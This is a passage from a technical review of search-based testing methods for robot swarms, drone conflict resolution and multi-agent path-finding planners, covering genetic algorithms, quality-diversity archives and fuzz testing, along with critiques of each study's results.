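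## Evolving test environments for swarms and groups of aircraft

A search for bad conditions can work without an archive or a surrogate model. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) of the University of York used a genetic algorithm to search for environments that expose faults in a flocking algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates the better ones, and drops the worst. The researchers ran every candidate in a simulator. At the time, most swarm researchers tested their algorithms in an empty arena or a few hand-drawn layouts. Wei's (2018) doctoral thesis of the same title repeats the flocking tests with a different score and adds two more swarm tasks.

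### Obstacles as genes

In Wei's tests, the search changes only the obstacles. Each obstacle is defined by five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its length, width and angle. The thesis used eight obstacles in a 6 m by 6 m arena, so a scenario θ has 40 numbers. The genetic algorithm treats a whole obstacle as one gene, so crossover swaps complete obstacles between two parent layouts.

The program redraws any obstacle that blocks the last route to the destination or lies entirely inside another obstacle. It also repeats any crossover or mutation that leaves no open route. This is simpler than the solver-based repair of game levels, but it discards a bad change instead of looking for the smallest correction.

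The swarms ran in ARGoS, an open-source physics simulator for large groups of robots. With ten robots in the arena, ARGoS ran at 1.3 times real time on Wei's computer, while another simulator ran at about one-ninth of real time. The simulated robots, called foot-bots, recognise their neighbours by their coloured lights and can exchange messages only with robots in their line of sight. Wei left out sensor noise and broken robots so that failures could be attributed to the control algorithm, and accepts that this may widen the gap between simulation and reality. Tests with real robots would have been expensive. By Wei's estimate, a laboratory would need 500 obstacles to build every layout of five obstacles from 100 shapes.

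### Three swarm tasks

In the flocking test, ten robots had to follow an eleventh, the "prey", from one corner of the arena to the opposite one. The prey had a clear route from the start. The others had only their local sensors, and a robot that lost sight of the prey followed its neighbours. If fewer than five robots were still with the prey when it arrived, Wei counted a total failure. The score depends on how many robots remain and how well their headings agree:

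F = (1 + ψ)R / 2T if R ≥ 5, and F = 0 otherwise

Here T is the number of robots at the start and R the number that remain. The angular order ψ measures agreement between the headings α₁ to αₖ of k robots:

ψ = |exp(iα₁) + … + exp(iαₖ)| / k

The alignment ψ is 1 when all robots face the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. If all ten robots arrive with the same heading, F = 1. If one of them faces backwards, ψ falls to 0.8 and F to 0.9. If only six arrive, perfectly aligned, F = 0.6. The search looks for layouts with a low F.

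For foraging, Wei used an existing method, the virtual pheromone algorithm. Some robots stop and act as beacons, each storing a number that serves as the scent in an ant trail, and the other robots follow the beacons between food and nest. Twenty robots had 800 seconds to bring food to a nest 4 m away. In task partitioning, six robots each carried an item part of the way and then tried to hand it to another robot. The score for both tasks was the number of items delivered.

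| | Flocking | Foraging | Task partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10, plus the prey | 20 | 6 |
| Simulations per method | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean score in random layouts | 0.654 | 4.96 items | 4.29 items |
| Mean score in evolved layouts | 0.215 | 1.13 items | 0.21 items |

Wei ran the genetic algorithm five times per task with a population of 20 layouts, which produced 100 evolved layouts for each task. All three differences are statistically significant, but the comparison is biased towards the genetic algorithm. Wei compared 100 layouts that had survived selection with 100 chosen from thousands of random layouts without regard to their results, whereas a tester who had run 3,000 random layouts would look at the ones with the worst results.

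The foraging results suggest how much this matters. The swarm failed to form any path between food and nest in 91 of the 100 evolved layouts and in 24 of the 100 random ones. At that rate, the full random set contained about 720 layouts without a path, more than enough to fill a list of 100. No food arrived in 35 evolved layouts and two random ones. That would make about 60 in the full random set, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The gap in task partitioning is wider and might remain in a fairer comparison. The significance tests also treat the 100 evolved layouts as independent, although they came from only five populations and many were probably closely related.

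The budgets in the table also exclude the simulations used to tune the genetic algorithm. Wei ran the algorithm 20 times for each candidate value of each setting. With a population of ten and 50 generations, testing one value takes 10,000 simulations, twice the whole flocking budget. For task partitioning, Wei skipped the tuning and reused the foraging settings, which worked well enough to produce the lowest scores of the three.

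### Seventeen types of failure

The thesis has stronger evidence on the variety of failures, because that comparison counts every random layout. Wei classified flocking failures by the swarm's last split into two groups. The 20 types combine ten classes for the angle between the groups' headings with two for whether the slower group moved at less than half the speed of the faster one.

With 12,000 simulations per method, the 400 layouts in the genetic algorithm's last generations produced 17 of the 20 types. The 12,000 random layouts produced eight, all among those 17. The genetic algorithm probably tried far fewer different layouts, about 1,600 across its 20 runs if each generation replaced only two of the 20 layouts, as in the settings Wei chose for flocking. The earlier study by Wei and colleagues had a similar result with 8,000 simulations per method, 17 types for the genetic algorithm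 and nine for random layouts. Its figures are not directly comparable because it used six obstacles and a score that measured cohesion differently.

The genetic algorithm does not reward variety. Some of the variety in failures must have come from the 20 separate starts, because the number of failure types within a run stopped rising after about 30 generations. Wei ended the runs at that point to save computing time.

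The seventeen types of failure may not represent seventeen different faults. When Wei re-examined the failed runs, most of the splits had the same cause. The prey turned to avoid an obstacle, a robot behind it also reacted to the obstacle, and the change in the robot's speed and direction separated it from the group. The classification describes how the swarm split, but a developer needs to know why. The result of 17 types against eight is therefore weaker than it looks as a count of faults.

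### Repairing the swarm and searching again

The foraging tests revealed a mistake in the algorithm. Its designers had tested it in a few layouts of their own and reported that it worked with and without obstacles. Their robots avoided an obstacle by turning left. In one evolved layout, a robot picked up food, turned left at an obstacle and lost contact with the nearest beacon. It then circled between three obstacles and the arena wall, and could escape only if another robot got in its way. At one point, six of the 20 robots were stuck there.

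Wei first changed the rule so that robots turned left or right at random, which got them out of that trap. But when Wei reran the genetic algorithm against the changed swarm, it found new layouts in which the swarm did about as badly as before.

The second repair was a potential field, in which beacons attract a robot and obstacles repel it. It raised the mean delivery in the old evolved layouts from 1.13 items to 4.16. In new layouts evolved against the repaired swarm, that swarm delivered only 2.16 items on average, and the original swarm delivered 0.67. The repair helped, but a tester who reran only the old failures would have thought the repaired swarm delivered almost twice as many items in hard layouts as it did. The flocking repair, which made robots speed up and turn faster when they fell behind, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The score rose from 0.215 to 0.398 in the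 old layouts and was 0.331 in the new ones.

A stored collection of failures is thus useful for regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back. It cannot replace a fresh search after each repair, because the earlier search adapted its layouts to the weakness that has since been repaired. The same would apply to a QD archive.

### Encounters among several drones

Wei changed the surroundings while keeping the team the same. In *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) instead varied how many drones met and how they approached each other. They tested ORCA-3D, an open-source algorithm that changes the flight paths of several aircraft to keep them a safe distance apart. They had small delivery drones with rotors in mind, and defined an incident as two drones being less than 20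 m apart both horizontally and vertically.

Drones on random routes through a large airspace would seldom meet, so each encounter is built around one aircraft, the own-ship, with a fixed starting position and velocity. A set of parameters describes the three-dimensional geometry between the own-ship and one other drone, called an intruder. Every intruder starts on a course that will bring it too close to the own-ship if neither reacts. An encounter of four drones combines three such pairs that share the same own-ship. The search can mutate the geometries, exchange them between encounters or remove an intruder.

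The search has two objectives: the encounter should lead to an incident, and it should involve as few drones as possible. Without the second objective, the search could keep adding drones until an incident occurred. Zou and colleagues use the number of drones as a rough indicator of how likely an encounter is in real traffic, and acknowledge that other factors matter. The two objectives conflict because a smaller group is less likely to have an incident, so the researchers used NSGA-II, a multi-objective genetic algorithm.

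This search found the required encounters more efficiently than random testing when applied to ORCA-3D. Most encounters end safely if the algorithm is even moderately good, so Zou and colleagues expected that random testing might need millions of simulations to collect enough incidents. *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense and Avoid Algorithms with Agent Based Simulation*, a York thesis, applied the same combination of simulation and evolutionary search to ORCA-3D and to a prototype of ACAS XU, an industry-level collision avoidance system for drones.

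The set-up leaves out some failures that matter for groups. It ignores incidents between two intruders, even when the own-ship caused them by getting out of the way. It also has no intruder that starts on a safe course and is endangered only because another drone swerves. Zou and colleagues say both cases could be dangerous and advise anyone using the method in practice to include them. They omitted these cases because they were looking for examples of faults rather than trying to prove that ORCA-3D had none.

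### What an archive would have added

The search by Zou and colleagues keeps a collection of elites but has no grid of measures, so a two-drone encounter eliminates any encounter with more drones unless the larger one is worse. This suits a developer who wants the simplest example of a fault. An archive with the number of drones and the intruders' angle of approach as its measures would also keep the worst head-on and the worst overtaking encounter for each group size. The developer could then see whether ORCA-3D had one weakness or several.

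Wei's 20 failure types could serve directly as an archive, with relative angle and relative speed as its two measures. MAP-Elites would keep a layout of every type it found, whereas the genetic algorithm can lose a rare type when a layout with a lower score replaces it. But the score would need to change, because every total failure gets F = 0, so one could not replace another in the same cell. Total failures could be distinguished, for example, by when the swarm broke up.

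For foraging, the number of obstacles would be a more useful measure than any description of the split. All of Wei's layouts had eight obstacles, but the trap that held six robots needed only three of them and the wall. Wei found this by following a trapped robot's path. An archive with a row for each number of obstacles could have produced the three-obstacle trap directly and might have shown whether two obstacles were enough. The second measure could be the number of robots stuck at the same time, which would separate layouts that catch a single robot from those that stop the whole swarm.

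Neither study used an archive, so nobody knows whether one would have found more faults on the same budget. Even with an archive, people would still have had to work out manually why a swarm fails.

### QED files controllers by environment

Quality-Environment-Diversity (*QED*) searches for controllers, but the measures of its archive are test conditions. The aim was to give a swarm a stock of different controllers so that it could switch to another one after a fault. Most such archives sort controllers by what the robots do, whereas QED sorts them by the environment the robots operated in, on the assumption that success in different environments requires different behaviour.

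The grid has six measures with four values each:

- the robots' top speed (5 to 20 cm/s)
- the number of robots (5 to 20)
- the area of the arena (4 to 25 m²)
- the number of obstacles (0 to 6)
- the range of the sensor that locates other robots (25 to 200 cm)
- the range of the sensor that detects nearby objects (5.5 to 44 cm).

That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. The algorithm follows the MAP-Elites loop, except that after mutating a controller, it draws an environment at random, which determines the cell where the controller competes.

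This makes the archive easy to fill. On average, 4,094 of its 4,096 cells held a controller at the end, while three archives of the same size that sorted controllers by behaviour filled 1,091, 130 and 127. According to *QED*, this difference does not prove that the controllers' behaviour was varied. When the researchers ran all the controllers in the same normal environment and compared them on a common grid, the environment archive had 49 distinct behaviours on average and the others had 55, 26 and 51. The same caution applies to test archives. If every measure is a setting that the program chooses, a full archive shows only that the program visited every cell.

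The experiments used ten simulated Thymio robots, which are small two-wheeled machines. All ten ran copies of the same neural network. The five tasks were gathering in one place (aggregation), spreading out (dispersion), flocking, patrolling the arena and patrolling its border. Each search evaluated about 2.4 million controllers, with 50 trials per controller. One search for the environment archive took about 900 hours on a 40-core processor.

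After the search, the researchers randomly gave each robot one of eight conditions: three faults in the front sensors, three faults that slowed one or both wheels, one that falsified the positions of neighbours, or no fault. They tested 250 such combinations on each task and looked for the archived controller that performed best for each combination. Before switching to that controller, the median swarm lost 23% to 25% of its normal performance, depending on the archive. Afterwards, the loss was 8% with the environment archive and 11% or 12% with the others.

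The table gives medians for each task. "Loss" is relative to the best controller in the same archive before the faults. "Performance" is relative to the best result from any archive on that task.

| Task | Loss, environment archive | Loss, behaviour archives | Performance, environment archive | Performance, behaviour archives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 5% | 6–8% | 93% | 91–94% |
| Dispersion | 8% | 11–12% | 77% | 84–87% |
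| Patrolling | 10% | 11–15% | 89% | 85–88% |
| Border patrol | 6% | 8–11% | 92% | 89–91% |
| Flocking | 64% | 76–79% | 21% | 17–24% |

The environment archive has the smallest loss on every task, but part of this advantage comes from a lower starting point. In dispersion, its best controller reached only 84% of the top result without faults, compared with 95% to 98% for the others, and after the faults its swarm still did worse than the rest. Its advantage is more convincing in the two patrol tasks, where it also performs best.

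No archive enabled the flocking swarms to recover from faults. *QED* attributes this to the robots sharing one controller. A robot with a slow left wheel has to steer differently from one with a slow right wheel, so a single controller cannot keep both in the flock. Giving each robot its own controller would fix this but would make the search far larger.

Evolving a controller in an unusual environment can help, as seen in video of the border patrol. Robots with one slow wheel circled on the spot. When the swarm used the behaviour archives, these robots caused a traffic jam that affected the whole swarm. With the environment archive, the healthy robots stayed close to the walls and avoided the faulty ones, and the swarm lost 2% of its performance instead of 7% or 8%. The controller had evolved in an environment with more and faster robots, where the researchers believe it had to avoid frequent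 encounters to do well.

The recovery figures also assume that a damaged swarm can find the best controller without spending time on the search. The researchers identified it by testing each archived controller ten times in simulation. A real swarm would need about 190 days to run ten 400-second trials of all 4,094 controllers. *QED* therefore suggests using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of a few trials to choose the next controller to try, or directly selecting the controller stored under the environment that the robots detect.

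## Disturbances, faults and team size in swarm tests

Wei's search moved obstacles but left out sensor noise and broken robots. A swarm can also fail because of events during the mission, such as another aircraft flying into the group, a robot estimating its own position incorrectly, or a teammate breaking down. Some tools that search over such disturbances use fuzz testing, a method from software security.

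A fuzz tester runs a program on many automatically altered inputs and uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to alter next. For ordinary software, it usually uses code coverage, keeping an input and altering it further if it makes the program execute lines that no earlier input reached. This works badly for swarms because each robot repeats the same loop of code, and a handful of tests executes most of it no matter how the robots move. Comparing the robots' paths instead would make every test look new, since even two runs of the same test give different paths.

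### Comparing tests by what the robots react to

Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021), in *Swarmbug*, proposed a quantity that falls between these two, the degree of causal contribution. It rests on a counterfactual: an object influences a robot if the robot would have moved differently without it. The calculation for one robot at one moment has four steps:

1. Run the mission and record the robot's position.
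2. Remove one object, such as an obstacle or another robot, and run it again.
3. Measure the distance Δ between the robot's positions in the two runs, then put the object back.
4. Do the same for every other object, and divide each Δ by the sum of them all.

The contribution of object o is therefore

DCC(o) = Δₒ / ΣΔ

and the contributions to one robot's movement add up to 100%. The program repeats this for every robot at every time step, which gives each robot a set of curves over the whole mission.

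In this invented example, robots A, B and C fly past one obstacle. The middle columns show how far each robot's position shifts when one object is missing.

| Robot | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without the obstacle | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm | B 50%, C 50% |
| B | 3 cm | – | 1 cm | 6 cm | obstacle 60%, A 30%, C 10% |
| C | 1 cm | 3 cm | – | 0 cm | B 75%, A 25% |

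B is avoiding the obstacle, and C is mostly reacting to B. Suppose the tester moves the obstacle closer and every distance in the table doubles. The percentages stay the same, so the program treats the second test as a repeat. In a third test, the obstacle approaches from the other side. C now reacts mainly to the obstacle, while A and B react mainly to C. All three patterns change, so the program counts the test as new.

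After a new test, the program changes it slightly to look for more unfamiliar behaviour nearby, but after a repeat it makes a large change.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Percentages discard the size of a reaction, so a robot that swerves by 6 cm can have the same pattern as one that swerves by 60 cm. In the procedure that the same group published a year later, a whole test counts as a repeat if even one pattern is familiar. If A's pattern had stayed the same in the third test, the program would have moved on even though B and C were doing something new.

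Jung, Ahad and colleagues built the later tool, *SwarmFlawFinder*, to look for unknown failures. It compares whole curves rather than single moments, using normalised cross-correlation, a score close to 1 when two curves have the same shape. To set the threshold, the researchers ran each mission 100 times without changing anything and took the lowest similarity they saw, which was between 0.75 and 0.87 depending on the algorithm. A test therefore counts as new only if it differs by more than the swarm's ordinary variation. Swarmbug uses a cruder rule, under which a test counts as new if it differs from all earlier tests by more than 10%.

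The list of past patterns serves the same purpose as measures in a QD archive, and the search resembles novelty search more than MAP-Elites. The search always alters the latest test, so once it moves on from a promising scenario, it never uses that scenario as a parent again. It also does not select the worst failure among scenarios with similar patterns.

*Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a University of Virginia thesis that brings this work together, argues that existing metrics such as swarm size and coherence capture little of how behaviour changes in response to the surroundings. This is a good reason not to steer a search by team size alone. But people can read a team-size axis and see that one failure needs a larger team than another, which they cannot tell from a difference in influence patterns.

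### Forty-two failures with fifteen causes

In simulation, SwarmFlawFinder adds a hostile drone that disturbs the swarm without ramming it. The search varies where this drone starts and which of four set behaviours it follows. A mission fails if a swarm member crashes into another member or an obstacle, or if the mission takes about twice as long as usual. Collisions with the hostile drone do not count as failures.

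Jung and colleagues collected 44 papers and 29 code repositories, which yielded 26 algorithms that would run. Only four of these showed cooperative behaviour and allowed outside objects in the simulation, as the tests required. Each test search lasted 24 hours.

| Algorithm | Task | Drones | Distinct failures | Root causes | Failures found without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | fly to a destination in formation | 4 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
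| SocraticSwarm | coordinated search | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Sciadro | search for scattered targets | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Pietro's algorithm | search and rescue | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | | 42 | 15 | 23 |

The 42 "logic flaws" that the paper reports are distinct ways in which missions failed, identified by sorting through 4,684 failed runs. The researchers traced them by hand to 15 root causes, three of which are the same problem in different algorithms: the drones detect objects too late. The developers acknowledged all 42 failures and confirmed 34 of the proposed fixes.

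Some of the causes could matter only in a group. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader had no code for avoiding its followers, because the developer had assumed that it would always fly ahead of them. The same swarm measured its progress by the average position of all its drones, so the leader kept going while one drone was stuck behind a wall. SocraticSwarm let drones bid for tasks but did not exclude crashed ones. When a crashed drone won a task, the swarm waited for it indefinitely. The search found this flaw by causing a crash earlier in the mission, although it was not set up to test broken robots.

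Failures also depended on combinations of conditions. Adaptive Swarm's mission included a moving obstacle, which the swarm could normally avoid. When the researchers removed the obstacle and repeated the search, four of the 20 failures no longer appeared.

### How much the guidance helped

The only baseline was the same tool without the influence patterns. This baseline made small changes after a failed mission and large ones after a successful mission. Given the same 24 hours per algorithm, it found 23 of the 42 failures.

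The gap is smaller for root causes, since the unguided version found 11 of the 15. When Jung and colleagues confined it to the area of starting positions that the guided search had explored, it found 33 of the 42 failures and all 15 root causes. Most of the benefit thus came from finding the right area, which an unguided tester could not have known in advance. The researchers attribute the nine failures it still missed to subtle timing.

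The paper's account of the unguided baseline is not entirely consistent. A case study reports that 24 hours of unguided testing did not expose the leader's missing avoidance code, but the comparison lists 138 unguided failures with that cause. The case study may refer to one particular crash.

They also estimated the full range of influence patterns by placing the hostile drone at points 0.2 m apart throughout the space. The guided search covered 63.5% of these patterns on average, and the unguided one 28.5%. The guided search was designed to raise this coverage, just as MAP-Elites is designed to raise the QD score, so the counts of failures and causes are better evidence.

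No comparison with a QD algorithm exists. Jung and colleagues did not run the genetic algorithm of Wei, Timmis and Alexander either, saying that its score treats a split swarm as a failure, whereas Sciadro splits on purpose. They accept that the search method could be reused.

### Fixes that pass ordinary tests

Each fix removed the flaw it targeted when the researchers repeated the 24-hour search. But the fixes interfered with one another when combined in Adaptive Swarm. One made the drones wait for stragglers and another made them more cautious around obstacles, so the swarm tended to stall. The search found 104 failed missions, all delays rather than crashes. After the researchers halved two of the parameter changes, another 24-hour search found no failures.

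Swarmbug gives a clearer idea of what fuzz testing adds to repeated runs. It starts from a mission that has already failed, proposes new parameter values and tests each proposal with varied starting positions for robots and obstacles. Jung and colleagues applied it to four algorithms, three with 20 drones and one with six. Seven proposals passed all 100 ordinary runs. Each was also fuzz tested in 4,088 to 6,311 runs. Only one passed every time, and the other six failed in 0.6% to 9.7% of these runs.

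The fuzz tests must have been harder as well as more numerous. More runs turn up rarer failures, but a proposal that failed in 9.7% of ordinary runs would have only about a one in 28,000 chance of 100 clean runs in a row.

The researchers then flew six small Crazyflie drones in a laboratory space of 3 m by 4 m by 3 m. Swarmbug had raised one parameter, the distance at which a drone starts to react to objects, from 0.3 to 0.6, and with that value the drones completed the course safely. With a value of 0.4, which the researchers had picked by hand and which had survived 200 simulated runs, two followers collided. They describe only one flight for each value and chose the value that failed themselves, so the flights illustrate Swarmbug's fix but don't measure how reliable Swarmbug is. Even in the simulator, 200 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

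They also warn that a fix for four drones may not work for eight. A single search with either tool would not reveal this failure, because both keep the team size fixed.

### Near misses as feedback

*RSFuzz* (2025) guides testing by how close the swarm comes to breaking a behavioural rule, which an influence pattern does not indicate.

For example, if drones must stay at least 1 m apart, the margin is the smallest distance between any two drones during the run, minus 1 m. A run with a smallest distance of 1.4 m has a margin of 0.4 m, and one with a smallest distance of 1.1 m has a margin of 0.1 m. A negative margin means the swarm broke the rule. A search that favours small margins will alter the 1.1 m run next, even though both missions succeeded. SwarmFlawFinder's unguided baseline used only success or failure, so it would not distinguish between these two runs.

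A QD search could use a margin of this kind as its objective and seek variety in influence patterns. The margin helps most when failures are rare, because the search can improve before it has found any. However, someone has to write the rule first, so the search will not aim for group behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### Position errors in larger swarms

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) varies the team size and studies interference that gives one drone a wrong position. The other drones adjust to the position it reports, and one of them may then hit an obstacle or a neighbour even though its own sensors are working.

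They simulated the Vicsek and Olfati-Saber flocking algorithms and ran 100 missions for each setting. The table shows the percentage of missions in which their search found a collision.

| Algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

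These figures measure how often a search designed to cause a collision found one, not how often drones with faulty positioning crash.

In every row, the rates either rise with team size or nearly reach their ceiling. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since their larger swarms were also denser and had less room for avoidance. Team size and density increased together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more drones from that of less space.

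Larger swarms also give the search more pairs of drones to choose from. In each ordered pair, one drone has the wrong position and the other reacts to it. Five drones form 20 such pairs, ten form 90 and fifteen form 210. If every pair had the same independent chance of being vulnerable, and 28% of five-drone missions contained at least one vulnerable pair, then 77% of ten-drone missions and 97% of fifteen-drone missions would contain one. These rates are higher than the 42% and 83% that the search found for the Vicsek algorithm. Pairs in a real swarm are not independent, so I would treat the calculated rates as rough, but the rates could rise with team size even if each pair became safer.

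An earlier version of the tool found collisions in 21% to 74% of the Vicsek missions, depending on the setting, but none with the Olfati-Saber algorithm. The newer version found collisions in most Olfati-Saber missions at every team size, so someone who had used only the earlier version might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm was safe. The simulations had no wind, and the obstacle and mission length never changed, so the rates could differ considerably under other conditions.

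### When a plain sweep is enough

The study by Yao and colleagues runs its search within an ordinary parameter sweep, which sets each factor to a few chosen values and tests the swarm at every combination. The sweep covers two algorithms, three team sizes and two position errors, with 100 missions for each of the 12 combinations.

Unlike fuzz testing, a sweep can estimate how often the swarm fails at each setting, if the tester repeats that setting many times with random starting positions. Fuzz testing picks scenarios based on the results of earlier ones, so its share of failed runs depends on the search as much as on the swarm. A sweep also makes thresholds easy to see, such as the team size at which congestion sets in.

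Testing factors together is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies with each added factor, as the number of cells in an archive does with each added measure. Taking k values for each of d factors gives kᵈ combinations. Suppose someone tests a drone formation with 20 to 300 drones in steps of 20, which gives 15 team sizes, and tries ten values for each further factor. Packet loss is the share of radio messages that never arrive. The times assume one run at a time and 26 seconds per run, roughly the pace of Swarmbug's fuzz tests with 20 drones.

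| Factors in the grid | Combinations | Runs, with ten repeats | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 15 | 150 | 1.1 hours |
| + packet loss | 150 | 1,500 | 11 hours |
| + radio range | 1,500 | 15,000 | 4.5 days |
| + sensor noise | 15,000 | 150,000 | 45 days |
| + two coordinates of one obstacle | 1,500,000 | 15 million | 12 years |

A formation of 300 drones would take longer to simulate than one of 20, so these times are optimistic. More computers would help with the fourth row, but not much with a scenario described by 40 numbers, like Wei's.

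Varying one factor at a time requires far fewer settings, only 45 for the first four factors, but it cannot find a failure that requires a combination, such as a large team and heavy packet loss. The four failures that disappeared when Adaptive Swarm's moving obstacle was removed depended on such a combination.

For most teams, combining a sweep with a search seems sensible. The tester sweeps two or three factors that matter to the swarm's operators, and a search varies starting positions, obstacles and timing within each combination. Yao and colleagues did this, sweeping team size and position error. A QD archive works in much the same way, except that a scenario found at one team size can become the parent of a scenario at another.

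### Team size and faults as axes of an archive

No published QD archive of test scenarios appears to use team size or fault rate as an axis. *QED* comes closest, since the number of robots is one of its six measures, but its archive stores controllers rather than test scenarios, and it introduces faults only after the search. QD-MAPPER searches for test maps but keeps the number of agents fixed.

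Each robot needs a starting position, so the number of scenario parameters changes with team size. CMA-ES and its descendants, however, require a fixed number of parameters. The tester could always list positions for the largest team and ignore the surplus, or describe the starting formation with a few numbers, such as its centre and spread.

Increasing the team from 5 to 15 robots in a 10 m by 10 m arena also triples the density. To keep density constant, the arena would have to grow to about 17.3 m by 17.3 m, and the robots would then have further to travel. An archive with team size on one axis and density on the other would separate their effects. Its objective should be the share of robots that fail. If a single crash counted as a complete failure, large teams would score badly because they have more robots to crash.

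Ten robots with eight possible conditions each, as in *QED*, allow 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) fault combinations, or 19,448 if it doesn't matter which robot has which fault. An archive could group these combinations by the number of faulty robots, while the search varies which faults occur, in which robots and when. The type of fault might also need its own axis, because Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm coped far better with a robot that had failed completely than with one in which only the motors had failed.

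With team size on one axis and the share of faulty robots on the other, a tester could find, for each team size, the smallest share of faults at which the search made the swarm fail. That share would be an upper limit on what the swarm can tolerate, because a better search might make it fail with fewer faults. Similarly, the newer tool of Yao and colleagues found collisions where its predecessor had found none.

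## Generated maps for teams of path-planning robots

The central planner of a warehouse fleet can run out of time or fail to find a workable set of routes before any robot moves. A tester can look for these failures on a simple grid, without a physics simulator. QD-MAPPER looks for them using a full QD archive, which none of the swarm tests had.

The planner's task is multi-agent path finding (MAPF), which *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) describes as planning paths that several agents can follow at the same time without colliding. In the usual grid version, each tile is either free or an obstacle, and at every time step each robot stays where it is or moves to one of the four neighbouring tiles. Two robots collide if they are on the same tile or swap tiles in one step. A solution with a lower total travel time across all robots is better. An instance is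 a set of start and goal positions, and a map with one instance is a complete scenario.

Finding an optimal solution to a multi-agent pathfinding problem is NP-hard, and in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of robots. But many real cases are easy. In *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2025) show that one planner can take very different amounts of time on instances with the same map and number of robots. They also find that no planner is fastest on every instance.

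Most tests of multi-robot path planners use a benchmark of 33 human-designed maps that Stern and colleagues assembled. Qian and colleagues object that a fixed set cannot cover every way a planner might fail, and that developers may tune their planner to it. Developers also tend to test on only some of the maps, so they can choose ones that favor their planner, deliberately or not.

### Six planners and how they get stuck

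Qian and colleagues tested six planners:

- CBS (conflict-based search) plans a shortest path for each robot separately and then resolves the collisions one by one until it has the cheapest collision-free solution.
- EECBS is a faster variant of CBS that accepts any solution within a set factor of the lowest cost, here 1.5.
- PBS (priority-based search) resolves a collision by giving one of the two robots priority, so that the other has to plan around it.
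- PIBT moves all robots one step at a time towards their goals and settles conflicts with a fixed priority rule.
- LaCAM3 searches over the joint positions of the whole team and uses PIBT to propose the next ones.
- LTF (Learn to Follow) gives each robot a guide path that ignores the others, and a neural network that sees only the robot's surroundings then chooses each move.

Narrow corridors are a problem for CBS because robots cannot pass each other. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor one tile wide, CBS tries two fixes, each barring one robot from the contested tile at that moment. The barred robot waits a step, the two meet again slightly later, and CBS must split the search again. If the number of branches doubles each time, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 branches.

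PBS can miss a solution that exists. In an invented example, robots A and B stand at opposite ends of a five-tile corridor and have to swap ends. Both ends are closed, and a pocket one tile deep opens off the middle tile. If A has priority, it takes the shortest path and reaches the middle after two steps, but B needs three steps to get into the pocket. The same problem arises for A if B has priority. Both robots would arrive if one of them waited one step before setting off, but PBS never tries this because the robot with priority ignores the other when it plans.

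When LaCAM3 fails on a map, it has run out of time. According to *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023), the underlying algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a solution if one exists, given enough time. The search is difficult because a hundred robots with up to five options each have up to 5¹⁰⁰ joint moves, roughly 10⁷⁰. The algorithm therefore generates joint positions one at a time instead of listing them all. The version in *Engineering LaCAM* (2023) keeps searching after its first solution to find better ones.

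### From better warehouses to harder maps

The method began as a way to help planners. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Yulun Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) used QD search to rearrange the shelves of simulated warehouses. (Yulun Zhang is not the Zhang of the level-repair study.) The objective was throughput, the average number of tasks that the robots finish per time step. The measures were the number of separate shelf blocks and the average length of a task.

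In a warehouse of 36 by 33 tiles with 200 robots, the best generated layout reached a throughput of 6.3. The human-designed layout became congested in all ten runs, with more than half of the robots waiting at some point. But the researchers chose 200 by adding robots until the human-designed layout performed much worse. With few robots, the two kinds of layout performed about equally well. A fairer measure of the gain is the number of robots the planner could handle, which was over 300 in the generated layout and fewer than 150 in the human-designed one.

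That search changed individual tiles and took up to 24 hours on a 64-core computer. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023), the same group instead searched over small neural networks that generate maps. With 200 robots, the best generator's layout reached a throughput of 6.79 tasks per step, compared with 6.35 for the earlier method. The generators could also produce warehouses of 101 by 102 tiles, which the group tested with 1,400 robots. At that size, the best generator's layout and the human-designed layout both became congested in every run. Another generator, whose training had also rewarded maps that needed little repair, had reached 6.74 on the small map. Its large layout avoided congestion in 90% of runs, and in those runs the robots finished 16 tasks per step.

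QD-MAPPER, by largely the same researchers, keeps the generator and the search algorithm but reverses the aim, searching for maps on which a planner does badly. A preliminary study, *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generate Multi-Agent Path Finding Benchmark Maps* (2024), covered only EECBS. Later that year, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five planners in *A Quality Diversity Method to Automatically Generate Multi-Agent Path Finding Benchmark Maps*. The version that appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026 added LaCAM3.

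### Drawing a map with one local rule

The generator is a neural cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell updates its state by the same rule, based on its neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. In the neural version, a small neural network computes each update.

A simple rule can produce long corridors by turning a free tile into an obstacle whenever the tile above it is an obstacle and the tiles to its left and right are free. If the seed map has obstacles on every second tile of its top row, each one grows downwards by one tile per update, forming parallel walls with corridors one tile wide between them.

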